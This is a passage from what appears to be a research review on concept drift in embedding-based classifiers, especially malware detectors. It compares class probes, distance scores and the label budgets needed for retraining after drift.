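Classifiers built on pre-trained embeddings may need updating less often. *Drift Happens* (2026) found that models built on fixed pre-trained networks lost accuracy more slowly over time on images and text, though they started with lower accuracy. For encrypted traffic, however, Liu and colleagues found that strong results on randomly split data didn't carry over to later traffic or to classifiers trained on fixed embeddings.

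Studies that refit a probe for every period can also overstate how well a classifier would perform in deployment. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) trains a new classifier on satellite embeddings for each time window and notes that this measures the information in the embeddings, not how well one fixed classifier would perform over time.

### Conditions and counter-cases

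A class probe is most likely to beat a distance score when the errors come from confusion between known classes. Shin and Kim measured the probe's better ranking on known classes, but the claim that class confusion caused it is inferred from the derivation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a counterexample from satellite-image networks tested on increasingly severe shifts. Declining the least confident 10 percent of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but this gain shrank to zero as the shift grew, and for the most overconfident networks, declining them lowered accuracy. The images still belonged to known classes, so knowing the classes doesn't guarantee that errors will be near the decision boundary.

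The embedding must also still separate the classes after the drift, because no probe can recover a difference that the embedding has lost. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) proves that retraining the last layer can repair some shifts near a network's output, but that no last layer works after some shifts near its input. For example, if drift makes an informative quantity negative for every new input, a ReLU unit that receives it outputs 0 each time. Researchers have to measure case by case whether real drift leaves the classes separable. In tests by Chen and colleagues, for instance, a CADE-style encoder placed many Admogo apps among harmless ones, and an SVM did worse on a multiclass network's embeddings than on raw features.

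Distance to the nearest class wouldn't flag malware inside the harmless region either. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY has the same weakness, since it can't detect an input that is typical of the wrong class in every direction.

The remaining condition is that the probe has recent labels. Stacey and colleagues' separately trained probes show that refitting can work, but they used 1,800 labeled examples per dataset. It is still an inference that a few labels would make a class probe rank errors better than distance does after malware drift. The closest test is AURORA, in which Herzog and colleagues retrained the softmax classifiers on CADE's and HCC's embeddings every month. Those classifiers ranked errors better than the native scores on some datasets but worse on others. The encoders also changed, so these results don't isolate the effect of refitting a probe.

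With few labels, a class probe could work better than an error probe. At an error rate of 8 percent, 400 randomly chosen apps include about 32 errors, which is very few for training an error probe on HCC's 128-dimensional embedding. A class probe can learn from all 400 apps, although only about 40 would be malicious if one app in ten is. Adding the 400 apps to the older labeled data could help, provided that malicious and benign apps still differ in roughly the same direction in the embedding.
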